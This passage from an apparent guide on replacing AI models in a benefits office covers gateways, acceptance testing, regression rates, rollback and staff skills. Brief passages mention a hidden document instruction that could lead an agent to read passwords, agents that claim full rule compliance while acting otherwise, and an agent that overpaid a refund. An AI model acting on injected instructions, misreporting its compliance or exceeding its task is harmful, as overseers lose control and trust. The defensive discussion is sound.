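A gateway is the office's own software through which every request to a model passes. The letter-sorter sends the gateway a letter and receives the name of a queue. Only the gateway contains the model's name and the supplier's password and required format. If a supplier stops accepting a setting, as Anthropic did with "temperature" in October, the contractor removes it in one place. The gateway can also record which model answered each request.

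The gateway's main drawback is that if it stops, every AI system in the office stops too. It also keeps all the passwords in one place, where a thief could find them, and someone has to maintain it. Programmers may bypass it when a deadline is close, because calling the model directly is quicker. Nayebi, Cai and colleagues call the problems that come from such gaps between a system's intended and actual design "architecture debt". The office can prevent most of these problems by giving the supplier's password only to the gateway. It should also own the gateway's code, or it will depend on the contractor instead of the model.

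Legal and business rules are safer outside the prompt. In the rule about prison letters, a model is well suited to identifying letters that mention a prison. Sending those letters to a specialist team is the office's decision, which ordinary code can apply the same way every time. If the office separates these steps, a new model only has to identify the letters. Managers can read a prompt but often can't read code, so the rule should be in a plain table that both staff and the code can use, with a note of the court ruling behind it.

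Some rules depend entirely on judgement, such as "treat the letter as urgent if the writer seems to be in danger". These have to stay in the prompt, but the office should copy them from its own written guidance so that the prompt is never the only record. Leaving a rule unwritten is worse, because a new model may not follow it. Tursio, which sells software that turns plain-English questions into database queries, moved its old prompts from GPT-4-32k to newer models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 followed the prompts more literally and left out steps that nobody had spelled out, such as sorting results when a question contained the words "over time".

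A schema is a formal description of the answers a program will accept. The office's schema might require one of twelve queue names, a yes or no for urgency, and the sentence in the letter that supports the choice. The gateway rejects anything else and either tries again or passes the letter to a clerk. Verint, whose software answers questions for call-centre staff, needed this kind of check when it replaced a model that was about to be retired. The company ruled out two possible replacements because they could not consistently produce the required format, as Casey, Roberts and colleagues report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). A third had similar trouble until the engineers added examples to the prompt.

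An answer can fit the schema and still be wrong. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave nine models a set of chess puzzles with a list of the legal moves. One model could only choose from the list, so it never made an illegal move, but it solved only 7% of the puzzles. The best model, which could write anything, solved 55%. A schema can also force a model to guess. If the office's list has no entry for "unclear", the model has to choose a queue for every letter, and staff aren't warned about the unclear ones.

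The office should keep its records and its agents' notes in its own files, in plain text where possible. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran each agent's log, its workspace and the program that calls the model in one container (a sealed package of software), so Anthropic lost the log whenever a container failed. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container, so that a new copy of the program could read it and carry on. The service runs on Anthropic's platform, so an office that wants to be able to leave still needs its own copy of the log. It should keep the full log as well as any summary, because nobody knows in advance which details a later model will need.

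Some systems store a user's preferences as a "soft prompt", a set of numbers trained to steer one particular model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that these numbers become incompatible when a model with a different internal structure replaces the original, and proposes training a small converter. This may take less computing than training a new soft prompt, but an office that has kept the original training examples can do either.

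Prompts belong under version control, software that keeps every version of a file with the date, the author and a note on each change. For each sentence in the prompt, the note should identify the letter that led someone to add it and the model that misread that letter. With these notes, staff at the benefits office could have explained all sixty sentences in their prompt instead of twenty-two. This depends on people writing useful notes, since a note such as "fixed bereavement" will mean little in three years. A manager can refuse any change to the prompt that comes without a letter to add to the acceptance tests.

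The office needs a translation layer between the AI system and an old database to convert requests into the form the database requires. Suppose the claimants' database records a bereavement as "07B". The AI system sends a request to record a bereavement, and the layer converts it to that code, which would otherwise end up in the prompt, the schema and the reports. The office can then replace the model this year and the database in ten years without either change affecting the other. But programmers will be tempted to put rules in the layer that belong elsewhere, and it can grow into a legacy system of its own. It can also hide faults. If the layer turns every unknown code into "other", staff may never learn that those codes exist.

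### Open protocols

The office can also connect its tools and data through an open protocol such as the Model Context Protocol. On July 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at more than 400 million, a fourfold increase this year. These figures exaggerate the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Forkast cites a more useful figure from a survey by the vendor Stacklok, which found that 41% of software organisations were using the protocol in limited or broad production. Benefits offices are probably well behind software companies.

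According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the governing board of the protocol's foundation decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep full control of its technical direction. Gamba and colleagues worried about control by platform companies. This division of authority reduces that danger but does not remove it, because maintainers can work for the same companies. One maintainer, Caitie McCaffrey, is an engineer at Microsoft.

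The July release also showed that a standard can change in ways that disrupt its users. It removed the opening exchange and the session numbers that earlier connections relied on, so some developers have to rewrite their connections before they can use the new version. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that before that release the project had no formal policy on removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that the project now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. That is twice the notice OpenAI promises for its general models.

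One of the features being phased out, "sampling," lets a tool use the model of whichever AI system is calling it. Jaiswal gives July 28, 2027 as the earliest date for its removal. The project now advises toolmakers to have their tools call a model supplier directly, but a tool that does so contains its own model name, which will need changing when that model is retired. The office should send these calls through its gateway too.

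### Counting the changes

Suppose four programs in the benefits office use the same rented model: the letter-sorter, an urgency scorer, the reply-drafting agent and a program that summarises case files. The table shows how many places someone would have to change or recheck if the supplier retired the model.

| What needs changing or rechecking | Direct design | Modular design |
|---|---|---|
| Model names, passwords and settings | 4 | 1 |
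| Code that reads the model's answers | 4 | 1 |
| Copies of legal and business rules in prompts | 6 | 0 |
| Database connections in the supplier's own format | 3 | 0 |
| Agent's notes in the supplier's own format | 1 | 0 |
| Procedures that mention an urgency score of 70 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompts | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | **7** |

In the modular design, one program turns the urgency score into "urgent" or "not urgent" for every team, so the office has to reset only one cutoff.

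The modular design removes 18 of the 25 places (72%), but probably a smaller share of the work, because the four prompts and the urgency threshold remain and need testing on real letters. This is a good reason to doubt a contractor who promises that switching costs will fall by the same 72%. The shorter list also reduces the risk of missing something, though that benefit is harder to price.

Modular design can even make some changes harder. To add a queue for energy grants, the office would have to change three parts of the direct design (the sorter's prompt, the code that reads its answers and one database connection) but four parts of the modular design (the prompt, the schema, the table of rules and the translation layer). The office could avoid this by keeping the queue names in one file that all four parts read. Parnas's method protects only against changes that the designers included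 on their list.

### Why models are not interchangeable

A gateway that can send the same letter to any model doesn't ensure that every model will handle it the same way, largely because models respond differently to the same prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the best prompt templates do not carry over even between models of the same family.

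Averages can hide most of this. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models, using eleven models and 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The transferred prompts lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but changed almost 10% of the answers. If the letter-sorter's answers changed at the same rate, about 380 of its 4,000 daily letters would go to different queues, while its overall score would hardly change. The test questions were deliberately difficult, so the actual number of letters would probably be lower.

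A prompt tuned for one model can also help another. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 transfers of tuned chess prompts between models, of which 31 helped, 16 hurt and 2 made no difference. At Verint, the prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku worked surprisingly well on the candidates to replace it. For one candidate, the engineers rewrote the prompt by hand, with a supplier's optimisation tool and with an automatic optimiser, but no version was clearly better than the original.

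Tursio had more trouble, even though its old prompts passed 98% of its tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, and its rewritten prompts passed all of them on GPT-4.1. Its software makes an average of 33 model calls per question, and other code has to read the results. If each call independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, about 3% of questions would involve an error. At one in a hundred, 28% would. Verint's answers go to people, who can often make sense of an oddly worded sentence. An office should therefore expect a small difference between models to cause more trouble when the model's output feeds other programs.

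Longer prompts seem more likely to keep working after a change of model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to the minimum that each of six models needed, then tested the shortened prompts on the other models. The ones that remained longer transferred more reliably. Two of the longer examples, of about 90 and 153 tokens, averaged at least 90% accuracy on the other models. Trimming a prompt to suit the current model saves a little money each time the prompt is used, but may make that model harder to replace.

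Models can also differ in how well they follow instructions under pressure. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured this in agents built on three models, whose compliance rates were 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8%. The worst model broke its instructions about twice as often as the best, though most users would not notice a gap of 3.3 percentage points. For a system that drafts letters about people's benefits, this difference in compliance may matter more than writing style.

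### When to use a supplier's special features

An office that avoids every feature specific to one supplier may do extra work for flexibility it never uses. Cleary, in *Harness as a Service*, describes a team that chose a programming kit for its product because it worked with many models. Only Anthropic's models passed the team's internal tests, so it used no others. The team still had to write extra code for managing tools and several versions of its prompts. Cleary would now build on Anthropic's kit, which would have given the team the supplier's improvements without extra work.

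The warning is fair, but it comes from one team that already knows which supplier won. An office that expects to run a system for ten years has more reason to keep other suppliers available. Even so, it needs only one well-tested model in daily use and a gateway that could accept another, and it doesn't have to maintain polished prompts for five models.

Whether to accept a special feature depends largely on what would happen to the system without it. A discount for sending letters in batches is easy to give up, because the office can send them one at a time and pay more. A supplier's hosted memory or agent-building tool is much riskier, because it may contain the only copy of the office's data or procedures. If such a feature measurably improves accuracy, the office may still want it, but should export the contents regularly and confine the feature to one module. Verint's engineers accepted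 a similar complication by choosing one model for most work and another for files, because no candidate met every requirement for both region and file processing.

### Evidence that modular design pays

Studies of ordinary software find more defects in code whose parts depend heavily on one another. In one study, summarised in DX's *The Cost of Architectural Complexity*, files in a system's highly interdependent core had 3.4 times as many defects as files at its edges. This does not prove that reducing those dependencies would remove the extra defects, since core files may also do harder work and programmers may change them more often.

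For thirty years, the US military has tried to buy equipment with replaceable parts. Under its "modular open systems approach", a weapon's parts have interfaces that are standard or whose specifications the government has the right to use, so that companies can compete to supply replacements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 weapon programmes and found that 14 reported using the approach to at least some extent. None had formally analysed its costs and benefits. Programmes that rejected it generally cited the expense and delay of development, but the approach is meant to save money after a weapon is bought, when 70% of its lifetime cost may arise.

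Two programmes that are adapting the same Navy missile made opposite choices about modular design. The Navy programme decided against it because of cost and schedule, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. It also did not obtain the data rights that a modular design would need. The Air Force programme at first proposed only to repackage the Navy's systems to fit inside a fighter, but its leaders insisted on a modular design. Its officials expect to spend more time and money on development and less on later upgrades. Comparing the two programmes should eventually provide some of the missing evidence, though the missiles are not identical.

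Adding modularity to an existing system is expensive. Managers of a new radar for the B-52 bomber planned a modular design, but then received orders to use an existing radar. They dropped the modular design partly because of the cost and time needed to modify the existing radar. The benefits office would face the same difficulty if it built four programs around one model and then decided to add a gateway.

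Not every connection needs a standard interface. A weapon can have thousands of connections, and GAO advises concentrating on those next to parts that are likely to change, that fail often, or that have to work with other systems. These criteria are close to Parnas's list. GAO also warned that published interfaces can help an enemy find weaknesses.

By August 2026 the military had carried out three of GAO's 14 recommendations. GAO reported that the military was still not developing a method for comparing costs and benefits, and preferred to tell programmes to use the approach. In 2023 GAO had also found that programmes did not consistently plan to check whether their designs were modular in practice, so the number of programmes that report using the approach is weak evidence that it works.

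The most impressive result comes from the US Navy, which in the 1990s replaced the specialised processors in its submarine sonar with commercial ones in an open design. The podcast Acquisition Talk (2022), which interviewed the programme's former deputy manager, Bill Johnson, credits the programme with a 60-fold fall in processing costs and a seven-fold improvement in sensor performance. Commercial computers were improving rapidly at the time, so modularity did not achieve all of this by itself, but it let the Navy take advantage of those improvements. The benefits office wants to do the same with new models.

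Parnas worried that dividing a program this way could make it slower, because its modules would constantly call one another. But when Anthropic separated its agents from their workspaces, the typical wait for a response to start fell by about 60%, because agents no longer had to wait for a workspace they might not need. This is Anthropic's own account of its product, and a badly placed division could still slow a system down.

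### Leaving room for better models

The software around a model often contains workarounds for the model's weaknesses. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so engineers added a step that cleared its working text and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and the step became "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes removing such steps a regular part of the work as models improve.

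Other parts of an institution can come to depend on a workaround in its software. Suppose the benefits office's first model couldn't process long letters reliably, so the contractor split them into single pages. Managers then set targets for pages per day, and the statistics team counted pages. A later model can process whole letters, but the office keeps splitting them because its targets and statistics depend on pages. To avoid this, the contractor should combine the page results before they leave the module, so that everyone else gets one result per letter. The note in version control should name the weakness and the model that had it, and staff should try removing the workaround whenever they test a new model.

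The office will also want to change who does each step, so it can give a step the same interface whether a person, fixed code or a model does the work. The urgency check, for example, would take a letter and return a yes or no, the reason, and a record of who or what decided. At first the model might suggest an answer for a clerk to confirm. If the model proves reliable, the office could let it decide the clear cases alone. If errors appear, a manager could send every letter back to the clerks that afternoon, provided the office has kept their screens working and has enough trained people to use them.

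A more capable model may make safeguards more necessary, so they need different treatment from workarounds. Anthropic originally ran code written by Claude in the same place as the passwords for other systems, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document could have led Claude to read the passwords. Restricting what each password allowed would have helped, but it would have assumed that Claude could not do much with limited access. Anthropic instead moved the passwords out of the code's reach. The benefits office could likewise give its reply-drafting agent a database account that has no permission to change claimants' bank details, rather than rely on each new model to obey a prompt that forbids such changes.

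## Testing a successor and switching over

Somebody has to test a new model before the benefits office's gateway passes live letters to it. Many developers skip this step. Kim (*When the Model Retires*, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the old model's shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

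Some of these projects were probably idle, and Kim's reviewers classed only 40% of a sample of late moves as repairs to live software. But experience and good design did little to get developers to move on time. Projects that already used something like a gateway were about as late as the rest, and so were projects facing their second retirement. Longer notice seemed to help more. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before withdrawing one service, only about one in seven moves came late, though developers may have planned ahead because leaving that service meant rewriting code.

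### Building acceptance tests

Most of the office's acceptance tests should be letters that people really sent, with personal details removed. A random sample of 1,000 from the past year shows how a model handles ordinary post. The office should add rare letters and letters where a mistake would be serious, such as requests for emergency money and letters from prisons, along with every letter that has led someone to change the prompt. It should score the two groups separately, because the added letters are harder than usual and would distort the average.

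Two experienced clerks should label each letter without seeing the other's answer or the old model's. If they disagree on four letters in a hundred, a model that scores 98% may only be matching one clerk's choices on the disputed letters. The office can count either queue as correct for a letter that is truly ambiguous.

Tursio, the company that moved its database-query prompts between versions of GPT, drew 110 test questions from hundreds of customer workloads. Tripathi and colleagues explain that the company's older tests covered only questions customers already asked, so the new set also included reworded questions and ones that had failed after earlier model changes. Whenever an older test still failed on a new model, the company extended the new set.

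The office should hide about a third of its test letters from the contractor and the model's supplier, so that neither can tune the system to pass them. If the model scores 98% on the visible letters and 93% on the hidden ones, the contractor has probably fitted the prompt to the visible letters. Once the office tells the contractor which hidden letters the model got wrong, the office needs new hidden letters. Testing a hosted model sends the hidden letters to its supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them or training on them.

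*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests automatically after any change to the model or the prompt, or a major change to the documents the system uses. The tests check for failures such as new factual errors or leaked personal data, and allow the wording of answers to vary.

### New errors behind an unchanged average

Suppose the office runs both models on 1,000 letters, and each sorts 950 of them correctly:

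| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Both models are 95% accurate, but in every 1,000 letters, the new one missorts 30 that the old one sorted correctly. Over a million letters a year, that comes to 30,000 new errors. The new model also corrects 30,000 old errors, but these corrections don't fully offset the new errors, because staff are used to looking for the old model's mistakes.

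The new-error rate is

new errors ÷ all letters tested = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it this way, but other papers use different denominators. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of letters the old model got right, which gives 3.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't make, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. A contractor could truthfully report any of these figures, so the office should choose the formula before the test.

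None of them measures harm. A day in the wrong queue matters far more for a letter from someone with no money for food than for a letter about a new address. The office might decide in advance to reject any successor that makes a new serious error in the tests, and to accept new minor errors if it corrects a larger number of old ones.

### How many letters are enough

Even a test with no serious errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians treat 3 ÷ *n* as the highest plausible rate after an error-free test, a convention called the rule of three. After 3,000 letters without a serious error, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 letters a year if the institution sends a million.

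The rule assumes that the test letters are a random sample of the letters it is applied to. If emergency requests make up 40 of the 4,000 letters that arrive each day, a random 3,000 will contain only about 30. A model that sorts all 30 correctly could still miss 10% of emergency requests, or four people a day. To lower that limit to 1%, the office needs 300 emergency letters. These take about eight working days to arrive, so the office should start saving them well before the test.

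The new-error rate is uncertain too. With 30 new errors in 1,000 letters, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 4.3%, or 20,000 to 43,000 letters a year.

### What studies of model changes have found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed.

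A year later, in the Apple study *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured new errors directly. They fine-tuned successive open models for the same tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a multiple-choice language test rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet the answers to 10.3% of all the questions changed from right to wrong. New errors were more common when the two models had similar scores, so a successor that only matches the old model needs especially careful checking. Extra training that drew on the old model's answers reduced the new errors by about 40%, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which an office that rents its model usually doesn't have.

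Stronger models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. The questions tested specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Xu and Wu counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The average rose in six of their nine comparisons, but in those six, performance became reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. They chose tests that were difficult for the models, so the share would probably be lower for routine letters.

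The repetition was necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Xu and Wu took only one answer to each question from each model, 175 results across the nine comparisons changed from right to wrong. Repeated answers showed that 202 results were reliably worse, but only 87 of these were among the 175, so the single answers missed more than half. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found much the same with smaller models and ten runs per question. A single run missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. At a penny a letter, the benefits office could run 1,000 letters ten times through both models for £200.

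Agents that change records can fail in ways that question-and-answer tests don't reveal. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a test of 711 office tasks, run five times each, in which an agent had to leave a database in exactly the right state. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 3.7 and 8.7 percentage points below GPT-5.5, although both beat it on most public tests of agents. In 123 cases the agent went from succeeding almost every time to failing almost every time, and in 30 the reverse happened. The most common fault was doing too much, such as opening a duplicate ticket. In another case the model correctly calculated a refund of $662 and then paid $697. Toloka has a commercial interest in testing. It also ran the models in different months, so an unannounced change to the service might explain part of the drop.

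A new agent may also inherit its predecessor's notes. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one open model take over from another partway through a series of linked tasks, such as planning a trip. The successor tended to copy the working habits it found in the history. A strong model given a weak one's full history did worse than when it handled everything itself. Giving it a summary instead raised its average score from 23.7 to 29.9, which was still below its score when working alone. When the weak model took over from the strong one, it did better with the full history. Before upgrading its reply-drafting agent, the office should test the new model with the old notes, with a summary and with no notes.

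The office also can't rely on an agent's own word that it still follows the rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* reports 5,760 test runs in 12 regulated fields. Every model claimed full compliance, but their decisions under pressure differed.

### The limits of automated grading

Checking a queue name against the right answer is easy, but a drafted reply has to be judged for correctness, and developers often use another model to do this. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic graders for Verint's question-answering system with the judgments of three people. On Verint's own test set, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. A standard measure of relevance accepted 81% of both, so it could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

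An office that knows a grader's two acceptance rates can correct its scores:

share really correct = (share accepted − 0.38) ÷ (0.90 − 0.38)

If this grader accepts 80% of the old model's answers and 75% of the new one's, the corrected figures are about 81% and 71%, so the gap grows from five points to ten. But the 38% rate of accepting wrong answers was estimated from so few of them that the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 58%. Casey and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that includes this uncertainty in the final comparison of models. The correction also fails if the grader is more lenient towards one model's style.

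Even a simple grader can mislead if format affects the result. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once they removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below when the grader allowed differences in format. The office should grade strictly if another program will read the answers.

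People should read the new errors before blaming the model. When Toloka reviewed its most dramatic changes, it found tasks that the grader had marked as failed for trivial reasons, such as a missing time zone. Leaving out all the suspect tasks barely changed the results, but it might make more difference in a smaller test. Reading 30 letters would take the benefits office an afternoon.

### From silent trial to cut-over

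Acceptance tests contain old letters, so the office should next try the new model on today's post, in stages. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Who relies on the new model | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody; it sorts copies of the letters and staff don't see the results | One week without unexplained failures or delays |
| Parallel running | Clerks, who compare both models' answers where they differ | No new serious error among 300 emergency letters |
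| Small share | Teams that receive 5% of the post | Staff correct no more letters than under the old model |
| Gradual increase | The same teams at 20%, then 50% | The same, after several days at each level |
| Cut-over | Everyone | None; the old model stays ready as long as the supplier keeps it |

OpenAI ran something close to a silent trial before it released GPT-5.5. It took anonymised conversations typical of recent use of GPT-5.4 Thinking, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI warned that people's requests change over time and that the original context is hard to reconstruct, but in earlier research it had been able to predict whether a problem would become much more common.

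Running both models in parallel costs the office little in computing but takes up clerks' time. With the error figures above, the models would disagree on at least 60 letters in every 1,000, or 240 a day. At two minutes each, that is a full day's work for one clerk. Clerks should also check a sample of the letters on which the models agree, because both may choose the same wrong queue. An agent tested this way needs a copy of the database, or it might repeat every payment the current agent makes.

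Once the new model handles live work, the gateway should send all of a claimant's letters to the same model, so that two models don't sort them differently. Giving the new model a small share of claimants limits the harm from a fault, but a rare fault then takes longer to appear. At 5%, the new model would receive two emergency letters a day, so collecting 300 would take 150 working days, much longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises. The evidence on rare letters therefore has to come from the earlier stages. The live stages mainly show whether the rest of the office can cope with the new model.

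After the switch, the office should keep sending a few letters with known answers through the system every day to catch errors that the software hides. Kim found such silent failures in about 8% of the genuine moves between models. In one application that identified dog breeds, every answer became "Golden Retriever".

### Rollback, removal and records

Rollback means returning live work to the old system. The office should decide in advance what would trigger it, such as the new model missing one emergency letter that the old model would have caught, and let the manager on duty order it without waiting for a committee. The office must also restore the old prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that moving a prompt from one model to another can have a different effect from moving one in the opposite direction, so a prompt rewritten for the successor may make the old model perform worse.

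Rolling back doesn't move letters that the new model has already put in the wrong queue. Staff can use the gateway's log to find and re-sort every letter the new model handled, but an agent's payments and replies are harder to undo. TSB could not go back at all once it had moved its customers' data. An office that rents its old model can't roll back after the model's retirement date, and from then on it needs another approved model or people who can do the work.

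Sheng and Lu tested sending only the riskiest cases back to the old model, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for signs that could predict a new error, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped. Their method also needs access to the models' internal calculations, so it is not yet a practical safeguard for an office that rents its model.

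Once the successor has proved reliable, the office has to remove the old system. The safest way is to block access first and wait at least until the month-end statistics have run, in case a forgotten spreadsheet still depends on the old system. Then the office can delete the code, cancel the passwords and end the hosting contract.

The office's records have to remain readable after the system is retired. If a claimant appeals three years later, the office may need to show which model sorted the letter, which prompt it used, what it returned and whether a clerk changed the result. Nobody can rerun a retired commercial model to find out. The office should store these records, along with the test results that justified the switch, in a form that staff can read without the old software. It should delete them when the legal retention period ends.

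### Replacing a whole system piece by piece

Replacing the entire letter system, including the contractor's code and the staff's screens, is a larger job than changing the model. In 2004, the software engineer Martin Fowler described a way to replace a whole system gradually. He named it after the strangler fig, which sprouts high in another tree, sends roots down around the trunk, and can eventually stand alone after that tree has died.

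In software, the method works like this:

1. Put a routing layer in front of the old system and let it pass everything through unchanged.
2. Build one function of the new system, such as handling changes of address.
3. Run the old and new versions of that function in parallel and compare the results.
4. Route the live work for that function to the new system.
5. Delete the old version, then start on the next function.

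A single cut-over avoids the expense of running two systems and keeping their data consistent. It can be the better choice for a small system, or one whose data can't sensibly be divided. But it delays most of the evidence about whether the new system works until the weekend of the switch, when all the mistakes appear at once. With the strangler fig method, a failure affects one function, and the office learns from it before moving the next. Claimants also benefit from the first improvements years earlier, but the office has to pay for temporary code to connect the old and new systems.

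The greatest danger of the gradual method is that the office never finishes. Suppose the old system costs £1.0 million a year, of which £0.8 million goes on fixed costs such as hosting and specialist staff. The office moves the easiest 80% of the functions to a new system that costs £0.5 million a year. The old system still costs £0.84 million, so the total rises to £1.34 million. The office stops paying the £0.8 million in fixed costs only when it moves the last function, which is probably the hardest to move, and by then the director may want to fund something new instead.

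To avoid running two systems permanently, the office should move at least one difficult function early, add nothing to the old system, and set aside money at the start for removing it. Managers should track how many functions remain on the old system, because a count of those already moved looks reassuring even when work has stopped. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale if one awkward queue stays on the old model after the others have switched.

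### Approval rules that are too slow

An office with good tests can still miss its deadline because of its own approval rules. *Scenario 6*, a case study from the Australian government, describes a model that sorted citizens' complaints with 85% accuracy but never went into service. The model needed frequent updates, but the agency required extensive documentation and manual approval for even minor code changes. The IT division was too busy to change the process, and the project stalled.

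These rules exist for good reasons. TSB's IT department dropped an important test without telling the board, and a stricter process might have prevented that. But a 90-day review cannot be completed within a 60-day notice period, and staff facing that deadline may look for a way around the review.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a supplier's new release may not trigger an institution's ordinary change control, because the institution didn't make the change itself. The paper proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes and reinstating it only after new tests, with no exceptions for agents in the paper's top two tiers. This makes sense if the supplier has replaced the model without warning. But if the old version is still available, the office can keep using it until the new one passes. Suspending the letter-sorter in that case would needlessly create a backlog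 of 4,000 letters a day.

A better arrangement is to approve the procedure once and then check that each change has followed it. The service manager could sign off within two days on a successor from the same supplier that does the same job with the same data, if it passes the acceptance tests and a rollback is ready. A new supplier, a new kind of personal data or a new power, such as sending replies without a clerk, would still need the full review. The office should audit a few of the quick approvals each year, because managers will be tempted to describe large changes as small ones.

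### Using AI to replace old software

AI can also do some of the work of replacement. Kim found that 43% of the changes in the study's sample credited an AI coding assistant as co-author. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes a larger effort, in which three developers carried out 39 migrations in a year. A language model generated about 69% of the 93,574 edits, and the developers estimated that the work took half the usual time. Translating an undocumented benefits system is harder, because the changes at Google were mostly repetitive, such as making identification numbers longer, and the company had extensive automatic tests.

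Morgan Stanley used AI mainly to explain old code. Its in-house tool describes in plain English what the code does, and programmers use the descriptions to write a modern version. The bank told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that the tool had reviewed nine million lines that year and saved developers about 280,000 hours. These savings, like the UK environment department's report of nine months' repairs in four weeks, are the organisations' own estimates. They cover the programming more than the years of checking and switching over that may follow.

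A correct translation of old code can still leave an office not knowing why its rules exist. Suppose the old code sends any letter containing "HMP", the abbreviation before the names of British prisons, to queue 14 because a court ruling made prison letters urgent. An AI tool can write modern code that does the same thing and passes every test, but the new code won't record the ruling. If queue 14 closes next year, a programmer who understands the code may still send those letters to the general queue. An AI tool asked to explain the rule might suggest a plausible but wrong reason, such as security.

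Tests based on the old system's output have a similar weakness. They are very good for finding mistakes in the translation, because ordinary code should give the same answer every time and the office can replay millions of past cases. But if the old system has been underpaying some claimants for ten years, the new one will have to underpay them too to pass. The tests also can't cover situations that have never arisen, such as a change in the law.

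The office should therefore have the tool list every rule it finds, with the lines of code that contain it, before anyone translates anything. Caseworkers and lawyers can then trace each rule to a law, a policy or a decision, and mark it to keep, change or drop. Some rules will have no explanation that anyone can find. The office can carry those over for now, as long as it labels them as unexplained and names someone to investigate each one.

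## Keeping staff able to work without the system and rehearsing its removal

The benefits office could have a good contract, a gateway and a successor in testing, and still be unable to switch off its letter-sorter today. If it did, staff would have to sort 4,000 letters a day by hand until the successor was ready. After that, someone would still need to know the work well enough to notice the successor's mistakes.

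*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe whose accountants had used a specialised program for seven years to calculate depreciation on clients' buildings, cars and machines. The program worked well, but in 2015 managers moved everything to a general accounting system that lacked this function. The accountants went back to Excel and found that they had forgotten how to do the calculations. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match.

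The old program had been making an adjustment that the accountants did not know was necessary. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm had left this function out of the new system because it thought it was a "luxury feature". To recover, the accountants studied the regulations, worked out the old program's logic from its reports, wrote manuals and took courses. They also hired consultants from the program's supplier, which an office could not do if the supplier had gone bankrupt.

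The evidence comes from interviews, mostly with a few people who did this work, and nobody tested their skills before or after. One accountant had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. But the case shows how much harder it can be to remove a system after seven years than after two, when Pentagon staff could still go back to Excel.

### Whether people lose skills when they use AI

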